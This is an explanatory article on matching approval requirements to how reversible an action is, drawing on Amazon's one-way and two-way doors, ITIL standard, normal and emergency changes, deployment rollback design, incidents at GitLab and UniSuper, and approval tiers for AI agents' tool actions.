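# One-way and two-way doors: matching approval to reversibility, from organizations to AI-generated plans

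## What it means to match approval to reversibility

Most organizations want someone to approve certain actions in advance, such as making a large payment, changing a computer system or releasing a dangerous medicine. Approval takes time and attention, so organizations ration it, many by asking how hard the action would be to undo. Amazon's managers speak of one-way and two-way doors, and IT departments and banks have their own arrangements. Makers and users of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by calling tools, such as a command line or a payment service) must now also decide what an agent may do without asking.

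Suppose an employee rewords a web page and an engineer deletes a customer database that the company thinks it no longer uses, and each action has a one-in-fifty chance of being a mistake. If the new wording is wrong, someone can restore the old text in a few minutes. If the company still needs the database, its customers' records are gone unless a copy survives somewhere. Requiring an hour-long meeting for both actions would take an hour of several people's time to review a sentence, but requiring only a quick look from a colleague would leave the customer records with little protection.

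Something similar to the database case happened at GitLab, which hosts software projects. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), an engineer repairing the link between the main database and its standby copy accidentally wiped the main database's data instead of the standby's. The engineer stopped the command within a second or two, but it had already deleted about 300 GB. There were no daily backups because the backup program was older than the database software and had been failing, and the mail system had rejected the emails reporting the failures. GitLab recovered most of the data from a snapshot that an engineer had happened to take about six hours earlier for a load test. Copying it back took around 18 hours, and GitLab permanently lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

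### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

An action is reversible if someone with the right to do so can restore the earlier state with little effort or expense. In computing, people usually do this with a rollback, which returns a system to the version or state it had before a change. An action is compensable if nobody can undo it but someone can make up for it at a known, bounded cost, as a shop does when it refunds a customer it charged twice. An irreversible action has effects that nobody can undo or make up for.

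*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents, sorts actions in nearly the same way. Creating a file is reversible because the file can be deleted. Booking a ticket is compensable because it can be cancelled for a fee. Settling a payment is irreversible, as is deleting unique data that has no backup. The paper traces the scheme to the "saga" pattern of 1987, in which database designers broke a long transaction into steps and paired each step with an action to offset it.

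One of their examples, a sent email, is open to dispute. They count it as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint on recovery from agents' actions, puts deliberately sending content to outsiders in the most severe of its five classes, even where the sender can delete the stored message. The preprint's classification is safer, because a correction can fix a wrong meeting time but not a leaked password. In *Secrets in the code* (2013), GitHub warned programmers who accidentally publish passwords on its code-hosting site that "once a secret is out, it's out". According to its current guide, *Removing sensitive data from a repository*, a project's owner can erase a secret from the project's own history but not from copies other users have made.

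The blast radius of an action is how many people or systems it harms if it goes wrong. An approval tier is a class of actions that receive the same amount of review before anyone carries them out. Matching approval to reversibility means putting actions that people can easily undo in a tier with light or no prior review, and keeping heavy review for the rest.

### Who acts, what they saved, and when

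The same action can be reversible for one person and irreversible for another, so a list of action names is a poor guide to approval tiers. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent who acted already has the authority to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it.

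Whether someone can undo the deletion of a GitHub project depends partly on their authority and on how long ago it was deleted. According to GitHub's *Restoring a deleted repository*, an organization's owners can restore a project within 90 days, so a member who is not an owner needs an owner to reverse the deletion. Even owners need help to restore the project if other users' linked copies of it still exist. Restoring a project does not bring back its team permissions or the labels on its issues.

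AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, requires customers who delete an encryption key to set a waiting period of 7 to 30 days. The customer can cancel during that period. Afterwards AWS destroys the key, and in most cases nobody can ever again read the data encrypted under it. The key also stops working during the wait, which gives anyone who still depends on it a chance to notice. AWS advises customers who are unsure to disable the key instead, a step they can reverse at any time. Replacing an irreversible action with a reversible one that does the same job is often better than requiring another approval.

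Restoring a saved copy can erase work that other people have done since it was saved. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and another writer edit a different paragraph afterward, then restored the whole file from the copy saved before the agent began. This removed both edits in all four variants of the test. A procedure that compared and merged the versions kept the later edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and did not proceed when they were on the same line. These small tests on invented files don't show how often the problem arises in practice, but the mechanism is general. GitLab's restoration had the same flaw on a larger scale, because going back six hours discarded what users had done in that time.

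Even a successful restoration can also take days of work and disrupt service. In early 2023, Google staff left a field blank while setting up a private cloud for UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), the system then assigned the cloud a one-year term and deleted it when the term ended, without notifying the customer. Backups in separate storage survived, and staff of both companies worked around the clock for several days to rebuild. UniSuper's online services were unavailable for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*. Google Cloud adds that its operators had followed internal control protocols. They had no reason to suppose that they were scheduling the cloud's deletion when they created it, so a stricter approval tier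 for deletions would not have helped.

### What reversibility leaves out

Waghmare and Sufi treat reversibility and severity as separate questions, because a compensable action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it. A bank that freezes the wrong account can unfreeze it in a minute and refund the charges, but the customer may have missed the rent in the meantime. Conversely, an irreversible action can matter very little, such as telling a supplier a colleague's birthday. The likelihood of error is also separate, since a clerk who makes the same payment every month will seldom get it wrong, even if the payment is final. Familiarity affects that likelihood and how closely people look. Urgency is about what would be lost by waiting for approval.

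Published schemes for AI agents often combine reversibility with other factors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, bases the decision to interrupt an agent on reversibility, scope, cost, novelty and the agent's confidence that it has understood the user. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of action on a single scale that combines reversibility and consequence, with drafts for a person to read near the bottom and wire transfers near the top. Its highest class, the creation of further agents, is labeled "amplifying", which describes how far harm might spread but not whether anyone could undo it.

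A single ladder is a problem because its rungs call for different remedies. A backup makes a deletion safer but does nothing for a leak, while limiting how much an action can affect helps with both. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) therefore keeps reversibility and impact on separate axes. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) scores each action on consequence, reversibility, time pressure, exposure to attackers and whether an independent check exists. He ranks reversibility first because it "converts an error into a cost". Under his rule, a person approves each action that is hard to undo or has grave consequences, if there is time to review it properly. If there isn't, the machine may act alone only within limits that a person set beforehand, for example by blocking a suspicious network address with a block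 that expires automatically.

### When review is worth its cost

The trade-off fits in one line of arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance that the action is wrong, *c* the chance that review catches the mistake, *L* the loss if the mistake goes through, and *r* the cost of the review, including the delay. Without review the organization expects to lose *p* × *L*. With review it pays *r* and still expects to lose *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L* on the mistakes the reviewer misses. Review is the cheaper course when

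*p* × *c* × *L* > *r*.

Suppose that 2% of actions are wrong, that review catches half of the mistakes, and that each review costs $100. If a mistake costs $500, a review saves 0.02 × 0.5 × $500 = $5 on average. If a mistake costs $500,000, the same review saves $5,000. Review breaks even when a mistake costs $10,000. For a reversible action, the loss *L* is only the cost of undoing it, as long as somebody notices the mistake before it does other damage, so reversible actions rarely justify a review.

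*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses a version of this rule from the standard cost-loss model, which it credits to work from 1977 onwards. An answer goes to review when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss, *L*. This assumes that the reviewer catches every fault. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) also allows for errors that remain after review, including any the reviewer introduced. If a reviewed item is as likely to be wrong as an unreviewed one, review loses money however large *L* is.

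One reason to sort by loss, even though the chance of error counts just as much in the formula, is that losses vary far more. With the $500 loss, a $100 review pays for itself only if the chance of error is at least 40%; with the $500,000 loss, one in 2,500 is enough. Another reason is that it is very hard to show that an error rate is that low. Assuming the cases are independent, the formula in the paper on financial documents requires about 7,500 flawless cases in a row to support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in 2,500. Few companies delete that many databases, but they can usually find out beforehand whether a backup exists.

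The cost of review is less fixed than the $100 suggests. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of people checking AI drafts, includes in the cost of each review the delay to everything else waiting for the same reviewer. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that when reviewers can take only a limited number of cases, the cheapest policy gives them those with the largest expected saving after the cost of review, and leaves out any case where that saving is negative. Reviewing a reversible change therefore costs more than the review itself when it delays the review of an irreversible one.

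Actions can also affect one another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an agent whose mistakes spread through later unreviewed actions. In its example, the harm from one unreviewed action is a third of the cost of reviewing it. No action would be worth reviewing if errors didn't spread, but because they do, the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. The exact share depends on parameters chosen for illustration, but the finding that spreading errors justify more review matters for any agent that builds each step on the last.

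*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a version of the rule on an AI reviewer in 540 separate sessions. The instructions said that a full check took 27 minutes and a missed error would waste 10 hours, so checking saved time on average when the error rate was above 4.5%. The reviewer checked more as the stated rate rose, switching close to the break-even point, but it nearly always checked either every line or none, even though partial checks would have been worth something. At 5%, where checking everything and checking nothing would take almost the same time on average, 54% of reviews checked everything. The instructions also gave the reviewer the error rate, which few people who approve real actions can count on knowing.

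### Two ways to choose the wrong tier

An organization can waste money by heavily reviewing reversible actions. In the example above, each such review wastes $95, so reviewing a thousand small edits in a year costs $100,000 and prevents $5,000 in mistakes. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper arguing that AI should take over code inspection, cites an estimate that developers at large organizations spend 10–15% of their working hours reviewing each other's code. Some of that time goes to changes that are hard to undo, so the figure is an upper limit on the waste.

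The hours spent on reviews may be a smaller loss than the decline in reviewers' attention. Ghanem argues, from psychological research on complacency, that people who approve many single actions catch fewer mistakes than people who audit a sample afterwards. If many harmless requests lower a reviewer's catch rate from 50% to 10%, the value of reviewing the $500,000 action falls from $5,000 to $1,000, even though the reviewer still signs off on every request.

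An organization can also review irreversible actions too lightly. Skipping the review of the $500,000 action saves $100 but adds $5,000 to the average loss. The mistake is hard to notice because 49 times in 50 nothing goes wrong, and skipping the review saves everyone a day. Averages also understate the danger, because a firm that can absorb a thousand $500 mistakes over several years may not survive a single $500,000 one.

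Because of this imbalance, even a small chance that an action is irreversible can justify a review. Suppose an action is either the $500 kind or the $500,000 kind. Its expected loss passes the $10,000 break-even point once the chance that it is the $500,000 kind reaches about 2%, so an action that is 97% certain to be reversible is still worth reviewing.

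## Amazon's one-way and two-way doors

Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and its chief executive at the time, described one-way and two-way doors in the company's 2015 letter to shareholders, published in April 2016. He used "one-way doors", or Type 1 decisions, for decisions that are consequential and nearly impossible to reverse, and wanted people to make them slowly, after much analysis and consultation. Most decisions, he wrote, are two-way doors, or Type 2 decisions, which people can reverse if they dislike the result. He wanted individuals with good judgment, or small groups, to make these quickly.

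As companies grow, Bezos wrote, they tend to use the heavy Type 1 process for most decisions, including many Type 2 decisions. He blamed this habit for slowness, thoughtless risk aversion and too few experiments. He had reason to worry, since Amazon had grown from 30,000 employees in 2010 to more than 230,000.

Bezos cared about experiments because a few successes pay for all the failures. He thought a company should always take a bet with a 10% chance of returning 100 times the stake, even though it will lose nine times out of ten. This only works for a company that can afford to lose repeatedly, since ten such bets in a row all fail about 35% of the time. A company that stakes 1% of its original money on each would then have lost a tenth of it, but one that stakes everything on the first bet has a 90% chance of ruin. Making decisions easy to reverse helps by keeping the stake small.

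In a footnote, Bezos called the opposite mistake "less interesting", though he wrote that companies that habitually make Type 1 decisions by the light Type 2 process go extinct before they get large. He granted that there was "undoubtedly some survivorship bias", the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted. Someone who looks at large companies will find many that are too slow and few that are reckless, even if recklessness is the more common mistake. The letter is therefore a poor guide to how a small company is likely to go wrong.

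### Amazon's own drift toward heavy process

Bezos wrote in Amazon's letter for 2016 that process can replace the result it was meant to produce, and that junior leaders sometimes defend a bad outcome by saying they followed the process. In 2023 he still thought Amazon had avoided the worst of this. He said the company had a million and a half people and was still fast and decisive, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jeff Bezos*.

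In September 2024 Bezos's successor, Andy Jassy, told employees that growth had brought "pre-meetings for the pre-meetings for the decision meetings". He said more managers felt they had to review a matter before it could proceed, and people running projects felt less able to make recommendations because someone else would decide. Jassy repeated that most of Amazon's decisions were two-way doors. He told each major division to raise its ratio of individual staff to managers by at least 15%, and he opened a mailbox for complaints about bureaucracy. Fortune (2025) reported that by April 2025 he claimed the mailbox had led to more than 375 changes, though Amazon had not yet answered the magazine's question about what they were. For Big Technology's *Is It Day Two At Amazon?*, a former employee of eleven years heard much the same about bureaucracy from a dozen people in Amazon's offices. "Day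 Two" is Bezos's term for a company in decline.

Amazon might have slowed down even more without the distinction, so its troubles don't prove the idea useless. But Jassy blamed layers of managers, and a manager who believes in two-way doors can still ask to see a proposal first. Managers also tend to hear about the mistakes they let through but rarely about the good ideas they delayed.

### Deciding with 70% of the information

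In the 2016 letter, Bezos advised people to make most decisions with about 70% of the information they wish they had, because waiting for 90% is usually too slow. Nobody can measure 70% of an unknown amount, so the figure works as encouragement to decide sooner than feels comfortable. His argument depends on decisions being reversible. If a company is good at noticing and correcting bad decisions, being wrong may do less harm than people expect, while being slow is certain to do some.

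He applied the figure to "most decisions" without limiting it to two-way doors, but his later account of one-way doors shows why it should not extend to them. In the 2023 interview he said he had often acted as Amazon's "chief slow down officer". When someone brought him a one-way door, he would think of three more analyses of the decision and ask for those too.

In the 2016 letter, Bezos also recommends the phrase "disagree and commit" for a person who states an objection and then fully supports the decision anyway. He used it when a team at Amazon Studios wanted to make a series. He told them that he doubted it would be interesting enough, that it would be complicated to produce and that the business terms weren't good. The team disagreed and wanted to go ahead, and he wrote back at once to commit to the series, so they did not have to convince him first. He explained in 2023 that he would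 do this when a subordinate was closer to the facts and he wasn't sure of his own view.

That reasoning covers questions that nobody can answer in advance. If two people disagree about the height of a ceiling, Bezos said, they should measure it rather than average their guesses. If two teams disagree because they have different goals, he wanted them to escalate to a senior person early, since otherwise the side with more stamina wins. He did not mention another reason for caution with one-way doors, which is that an objection may be the last chance to catch a mistake, and a rule that ends arguments quickly can leave the objection unchecked.

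### Who sorts the decisions

Once someone has classified a decision as a one-way or two-way door, Bezos's rule determines how fast to make it, how many people to involve and how senior they should be. In 2023 he assigned one-way doors to the most senior executives and two-way doors to single individuals or very small teams deep in the organization. He did not specify who classifies decisions, or how.

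Amazon asks its employees to judge whether an action is a one-way or a two-way door. The person closest to the action usually knows the most about it, but also wants to proceed, and labeling it "two-way" removes the delay. AWS's *Elements of Amazon’s Day 1 Culture*, which presents Amazon's methods to other companies, lists recognizing two-way doors first among its keys to fast decisions but does not explain how to recognize one. When the interviewer Lex Fridman remarked that part of the skill was telling the two apart, Bezos agreed and gave examples. Fridman thought Amazon Prime, the company's paid membership program, was probably a one-way door but found it hard to be sure.

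The definition is also less clear than the image. Bezos's one-way doors are both consequential and nearly irreversible, and AWS's *How Amazon's "Day 1 Culture" can propel growth for SMBs* describes a two-way door as a reversible decision "with minimal consequences". The wrongly frozen bank account fits neither description, because the freeze is easy to reverse but not harmless. Some retellings leave out one of the doors. In *Fortune*, Suneel Gupta (2017) drew career advice from the letters and headed his first lesson "Any decision can be undone", although the text below it mentions both types. A reader who remembers only the heading will make the mistake in Bezos's footnote, treating one-way doors as two-way.

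Decisions that fall between the two types are the hardest to classify. Bezos counts some decisions as one-way doors even though people could reverse them at great expense. For example, his rocket company, Blue Origin, chose liquefied natural gas for a rocket's first stage and hydrogen for its upper stage. Engineers could have changed the fuels later, but only with a very big setback. He compared such technical choices to quick-drying cement, which suggests that a two-way door can become a one-way door over time. Many other decisions are compensable. Amazon Studios cannot recover the money it spends on a series that fails, but it can limit the loss in advance by setting a budget.

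The break-even rule for reviews also gives a way to draw this line. Suppose a quick decision is wrong 30% of the time and a slow one 10%, and the slow process costs $50,000 in delay and people's time. On average the slow process prevents one mistake in every five decisions, so it pays for itself only if a mistake costs more than $250,000, including the cost of reversing it. Below that, the decision is in practice a two-way door, even if reversing it would be unpleasant. At a company where the slow process costs only $5,000, the threshold is $25,000, so the same decision can belong in different tiers at different companies.

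### Turning a one-way door into a two-way door

Amazon's software engineers can also redesign a change to make it reversible. In *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, the AWS engineer Sandeep Pokkunuri states the principle as "Avoid walking through one-way doors". A deployment replaces one version of a program with another. Engineers update a large service a few servers at a time so that the rest can keep serving customers. For a while, old and new versions run side by side and share data. Pokkunuri writes that the most common obstacle to rolling back is a change in how servers store data or communicate with one another.

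His main example is a service that stores its records as XML and needs to switch to JSON, another text format. Suppose the engineers make the switch in one deployment. The first updated servers begin writing JSON, and the servers still on the old version fail when they try to read those records. The change becomes a one-way door as soon as a server writes a JSON record, because rolling back returns every server to a version that reads only XML while the JSON records remain in storage.

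The engineers therefore split the change into two deployments, which Pokkunuri calls Prepare and Activate.

| Version | Reads | Writes | Rolling back to the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1, the original | XML | XML | |
| V2, Prepare | XML and JSON | XML | Safe, because no server has written JSON yet |
| V3, Activate | XML and JSON | JSON | Safe, because V2 can read the JSON records |

The engineers can undo either deployment, but not both. Once servers have written JSON, going back to V1 would mean first rewriting all the JSON records as XML. The engineers therefore wait between deployments, usually for a few days, to make sure they won't need V1 again. They also check that every server has received V2, because many deployment tools report success once a minimum number of servers are healthy, and a server that missed the first deployment would fail when it tried to read a JSON record.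 After the second deployment, the software must still be able to read XML until someone has rewritten all the old records.

The split postpones the one-way door until the engineers have seen the new version running. An approver who can look closely at only one of the two deployments should choose Activate, because the engineers can still roll back to V1 after Prepare.

Engineers can't always recognize such changes by reading them. In another of Pokkunuri's examples, two servers signal to each other every five seconds to show that they are running, and each closes the connection if no signal arrives in time. An engineer changes the interval to ten seconds, a one-number edit that looks as easy to reverse as rewording a web page. But during the deployment, servers still on the old version close their connections to the updated ones because the signals arrive too late, and across a large fleet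 this can interrupt the service. The remedy is again to make the change in two steps, first making every server accept a ten-second gap and only then lengthening the interval.

Amazon's engineers therefore test whether a change is reversible. In a test environment that resembles the real one, they install the new version on about half the servers, then on the rest, and then roll it back in the same stages while realistic traffic runs. Pokkunuri admits that some earlier tests missed faults. One test environment had a single server for each service, and in another the engineers updated all the servers at once, so the old and new versions never ran together. Managers rarely have a comparable test when they label a decision a two-way door.

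AWS gives its customers related advice. *OPS05-BP09 Make frequent, small, reversible changes* explains that small changes are easier to reverse and their unintended effects easier to spot. *OPS06-BP01 Plan for unsuccessful changes* calls for a documented recovery plan that the team has tested before the change goes live, and for a policy on when to repair the new version instead of rolling it back. Teams may also authorize repeatable changes in advance if the changes follow a consistent procedure, much as IT departments do with standard changes. AWS rates the risk of ignoring its advice on small changes as low and the risk of having no recovery plan as high.

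Marc Brooker (2022), an AWS engineer, points out that gradual deployment reduces the blast radius of a fault but doesn't make the fault less likely. This works only if engineers wait long enough between steps for problems to appear, and check for them. If they wait only a few days, they can miss a fault in a program that runs only at the end of the month. A wait that short would also not have revealed the blank field in UniSuper's setup, which did no visible harm for a year.

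### The cost of going back

Bezos asked of two-way doors in the 2016 letter, "so what if you're wrong?" One answer is that reversing a decision can itself do harm. AWS warns that a new version can prove unstable while customers are using it, and the team then has to choose between disrupting them with a rollback and leaving them with a faulty service. Outside software, people start adapting to a decision as soon as they hear of it. A company that closes an office and reopens it six months later can rent the building again, but some of the staff will have found other jobs.

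Small reversible steps can also add up to a commitment that nobody approved. If twenty steps each build on the one before, and each takes a day to undo, undoing the first takes twenty days. Amazon's Marketplace, where outside companies sell on Amazon's site, seems to have become such a commitment. Amazon had already tried and abandoned two earlier versions, Auctions and zShops, which failed. By the time of the 2015 letter, outside sellers accounted for close to half of all units sold on Amazon, and more than 70,000 of them had annual sales above $100,000. Closing Marketplace would by then have been very expensive, though adding one more seller had never looked like a one-way door. Someone who sorts decisions one at a time will miss this, so an organization also needs to review their combined effect from time to time, or identify in advance the step after which going back becomes difficult.

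### Evidence for the heuristic

Most of the evidence that sorting decisions this way works comes from people at Amazon. Bezos was writing to his shareholders, and Reuters' *Amazon’s Bezos Defends Corporate Culture In Letter to Shareholders* (2016) reports that he was defending a corporate culture that *The New York Times* had criticized the year before. He did write that Amazon never claims its approach is the right one, and that luck plays an outsized role in every endeavor. His point about survivorship bias also applies to Amazon, because we rarely hear from founders who sorted their decisions the same way and failed.

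A more recent account has the same weakness. *A return to two-pizza culture* (All Things Distributed, 2026) describes a small team of senior people who built an AI assistant at Amazon. Leo Ohannesian, a product manager, had spent years in organizations where a project began with a written proposal, then went through review cycles and a search for funding. The new team skipped these steps, and he had never worked so fast. But there was no second team for comparison, and a few trusted senior people who use their own product every day might be fast under any approval rules.

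The engineering side of the idea has better support. *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) examines failures that occur when engineers upgrade software running on many machines. The dataset contains 123 failures, according to sysartifacts' *Artifact Review Summary*, and independent reviewers reproduced the results. According to slides on the study (2024), most of the failures happened because two versions of the software made incompatible assumptions about data. About 67% of the failures affected all or most users, and 63% of the bugs went unnoticed until after release. *UpFuzz* (2026), a paper on an automated testing tool, reports 15 previously unknown upgrade failures caused by incompatible data formats in three established storage systems, Cassandra, HBase and HDFS. Six of them crash the whole cluster, and four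 lose or corrupt data. Developers had confirmed eight of the 15.

These findings support Pokkunuri's view that format changes are a common trap and that engineers need to test for them. But they cover only failures, not successful upgrades, so they don't show how often upgrades fail or how much the two-deployment method reduces the risk.

A search found no study of management decisions that compares teams that use the heuristic with teams that don't. Such a study would be difficult to do well because people never try to reverse most of the decisions they call two-way doors, so they don't find out whether reversal would have been as easy as they assumed. Researchers would have to record the label and how hard people expect reversal to be when they make each decision, then follow the cases in which someone tries to reverse it.

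## Standard, normal and emergency changes in IT

Many IT departments take their approval tiers from ITIL, a widely used body of advice on running IT services. AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4* quotes ITIL's definition of a change as adding, modifying or removing anything that could affect a service. That covers both a password reset and a new data center. A department that discussed every change in a meeting would have little time for other work, so ITIL divides changes into three types. Standard changes are approved in advance as a class, normal changes each need their own approval, and emergency changes can't wait for the usual approval.

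PeopleCert, which publishes ITIL, announced Version 5 in January 2026. The name once stood for "IT Infrastructure Library", but the new introductory book drops that meaning, according to ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Changes Explained*. ITIL's advice on approving changes is almost the same. MKC Training's *ITIL 4's Move from Change Management to Change Enablement* recounts that ITIL's editors renamed "change management" as "change control" in 2019, then as "change enablement" in 2020 because "control" sounded restrictive. Version 5 keeps the 2020 name, and its glossary, reproduced in ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Management Practices Explained*, gives nearly the same purpose: to assess risks, authorize changes and manage a schedule so that as many changes as possible succeed.

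PeopleCert planned to release its detailed guides to each practice in the second half of 2026 and could revise the three types there. ITIL v5 Compass' *Change Enablement*, an unofficial summary, still lists all three, as does *Change types*, ServiceNow's March 2026 documentation for its change-tracking software.

### Three changes at an online shop

Suppose an online clothes shop keeps its orders in a database whose disk is nearly full. Adding disk space is a standard change. Months ago, an engineer wrote down the steps, and the people in charge of changes reviewed them and authorized anyone on the team to follow them. According to Metro State's *Change Management*, a page from the university's IT department, such a change needs a defined trigger, well-known and proven tasks, authority given in advance, and usually a low risk. Here the trigger is an alert that the disk is 80% full. An engineer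 opens the template for this change, follows the steps, checks that the database can use the new space and closes the record.

The shop reviewed the procedure for this change once, rather than reviewing each use. If that review cost $1,000 in people's time and engineers use the procedure 500 times, the review costs $2 per change. This only makes sense if all 500 uses are alike. An engineer who finds that the disk is a different make no longer has a standard change and should ask for approval.

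Next, the shop wants to install a new version of its checkout software so that customers can pay by bank transfer. This is a normal change. It starts with a request for change, a document that describes the change, the reason for it and the people it could affect. The request should also include a backout plan for returning to the earlier state if the change goes wrong. The engineers plan to reinstall the old version if more than 2% of payments fail in any ten-minute period.

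A colleague who knows the checkout software checks the request for technical mistakes. The request then goes to the change authority, which is the person, group or automated check allowed to approve this type of change. Metro State's July 2026 page *Change Enablement* assigns the authority according to the type of change and its possible impact. A small change might need approval only from a colleague or an automated test. Because a faulty checkout would stop all sales, the shop uses a change advisory board (CAB), a committee with members from IT, security, finance and customer service.

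The CAB's finance member points out that a sale starts on the day the engineers have chosen, so the engineers move the change to the following Tuesday. They enter it in the change schedule, a calendar of planned changes that stops two teams from altering connected systems on the same night. Many departments also mark periods when nobody may make normal changes. On Tuesday the engineers install the new version and watch the payments. In the closing review they check that customers can pay by bank transfer, record that the change caused no incidents, and update the description of the system.

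An advisory board is meant to advise. Karu (2023), who was then on the team revising ITIL's practices, writes in *ITIL 4 Practitioner* that many organizations "sadly and wrongly" turned it into a change *approval* board, which gave the practice its reputation for slowing changes down. The finance member's remark about the sale is the kind of help an advisory board can give, since the engineers could not have learned the date from their tests.

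The emergency comes on a Saturday night, when customers can't pay at all. The payment provider has shut down an old internet address that the shop's software still uses, so the engineer on duty wants to change the address in the settings. Under ServiceNow's default rules, this request skips review by colleagues and goes straight to the change advisory board's approvers, one of whom agrees by telephone. The engineer changes the setting, and payments resume. On Monday the team completes the paperwork and holds the full review it skipped on Saturday. The review finds that the provider announced the shutdown three months earlier, so the team could have updated the address as a normal change.

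Some organizations approve emergencies even more lightly. Boston University's *Engineering IT Change Management* lets staff document an emergency change after making it, with direct or implicit approval. It has a separate "urgent" type for changes that are not emergencies but cannot wait out the usual notice period. The change manager or a smaller emergency CAB approves these. Without such a type, someone who has missed a deadline has a reason to call the change an emergency.

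### Where reversibility comes in

The three types differ in how familiar, risky and urgent the change is. ITIL v5 Compass describes standard changes as low-risk and well understood, normal changes as having unknown, medium or high risk, and emergency changes as urgent, with any level of risk. UNC's *ITS Unit*, the university's rules for its IT staff, sorts changes by how common they are and how much they could affect customers. None of these definitions depends on whether the change is reversible.

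Change approval takes reversibility into account mainly through the backout plan, though an assessor who thinks of it can also count it as part of the risk. ITU Online's *Change Management ITIL*, a guide from a training company, advises that a change record should answer "What would we do if this fails at step three?" and that the change isn't ready if the answer is unclear. ITIL v5 Compass, however, lists the stages as registration, assessment, authorization and then planning, and puts the rollback procedures in the planning stage. An authority that follows this order approves the change before anyone has worked out how to undo it.

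Standard changes are more dangerous because nobody looks at the backout plan each time. For example, dropping a column from a database table deletes one kind of information from every record. Developers do this regularly to tidy up after redesigning a program. The command takes one line, works almost every time and is easy to document, so a team that had done it a hundred times could reasonably propose it as a standard change.

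Suppose the shop's customer table has a column of delivery notes, such as "leave with the neighbor". The new website doesn't use the notes, and an engineer drops the column. The next morning the notes are missing from the warehouse's labels, because the label program was still reading them. The engineer can add the column back, but it will be empty. Reinstalling the old website doesn't help either, because the notes were stored in the database. If the shop restores last night's backup of the whole database, it loses the orders placed since then, much as GitLab lost its users' work when it restored a six-hour-old copy of its database.

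The engineer could have avoided this by first copying each customer's number and delivery note into a separate table. Matching customer numbers would then have restored the notes without affecting the new orders. Renaming the column and waiting before deleting it would have been even better. The label program would have failed at once, while the notes were still there, and changing the name back would have taken seconds. As with disabling an encryption key before deleting it, the wait must be long enough to catch programs that run only rarely.

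The earlier arithmetic shows how saving a copy changes the need for review. Suppose one column in a thousand turns out to be in use, losing it costs $500,000, and a $100 review catches half of these mistakes. A review prevents $250 in losses on average, so the shop should review every drop, however familiar the command. If the engineer saves a copy and a mistake costs only $500 to repair, a review prevents an average of 25 cents in losses. The shop can then safely make the change standard, provided that the authorized procedure includes saving the copy and the tool cannot continue without it.

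If the shop drops the column because customers have asked it to erase their data, it also has to delete any copy after a short, fixed time. That later deletion is the irreversible step that deserves a person's attention.

### Emergency approval is weakest when mistakes are likeliest

An engineer handling an emergency often doesn't yet know what is wrong. The system is already in an unusual state, so a command that worked in a test may have a different effect. The engineer may be tired and has managers asking for news. There is less time to test the fix, and backing it out may bring back the outage. These conditions make mistakes more likely, yet the emergency process removes some of the checks that might catch them.

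ServiceNow's emergency path may also remove the wrong checks. It skips review by colleagues who know the system but keeps approval by the CAB, whose approvers may know little about it. An approver woken on Saturday night can judge whether the shop should accept a risk to restore sales, but usually can't tell whether the new address is correct. A second engineer might need two minutes to read the command before it runs, and would be more likely to notice a typing error.

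Approving emergency changes quickly can still be right, because delay is expensive. Suppose the shop loses $1,000 in sales for each minute that customers can't pay, so a half-hour review costs $30,000. If the fix has a 10% chance of making things worse by $100,000, and the review would catch half of such mistakes, the review saves only $5,000 on average. But if the fix deletes records from the orders table, and a mistake would cost $5 million, the same review saves $250,000 on average. An emergency process should therefore include a check for whether the fix destroys anything, and require a saved copy or a second engineer if it does. Most emergency fixes, such as changing an address, would pass this check in seconds.

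The best available figures don't show that emergency changes fail more often than others. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, found that 1.5% of emergency changes caused a new incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. The FCA's *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) suggests that staff may be especially careful in an emergency, or may not record a new incident when one is already open for the same problem. Another possible explanation is that some emergency changes aren't emergencies. Emergency changes made up 3–5% of changes overall but almost 20% at some firms, and a high share is a sign of poor planning, according to Metro State. If staff use the emergency path to avoid a queue, the emergency figures will include many small, ordinary changes, making emergency changes look safer.

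The FCA also found that firms with less legacy technology, meaning outdated systems still in use, made fewer emergency changes, and a larger share of those changes succeeded. So the firms that most often use the weakest approval process may also have the systems that are hardest to repair.

DORA, a research program associated with Google Cloud that surveys people who build and run software, suggests making the regular process fast and reliable enough to use in emergencies too. At the shop, a change would go through the same review by a colleague and the same automatic tests on a Saturday night as on a Tuesday morning, and these checks would take minutes.

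### Whether change advisory boards prevent failures

DORA's research is also the best-known evidence against CABs. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported it in their book *Accelerate* (2018), using the program's surveys from 2014 to 2017. According to *Chapter 7*, a reader's notes on the book, they compared four arrangements: required approval by an outside manager or CAB for every change, required approval for high-risk changes only, peer review, and no approval process.

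| Arrangement | Relation to software delivery performance |
|---|---|
| A manager or CAB outside the team approves all changes | Lower performance |
| Only high-risk changes need approval | No significant relation |
| Colleagues review changes | Higher performance |
| No approval process | Higher performance |

Forsgren and her coauthors found that teams that needed outside approval took longer to get a finished change to users, released changes less often and recovered more slowly from failures. They found no difference in the change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure. Their conclusion that outside approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all" goes further than their result on failures. Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing changes, quotes the conclusion in *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*.

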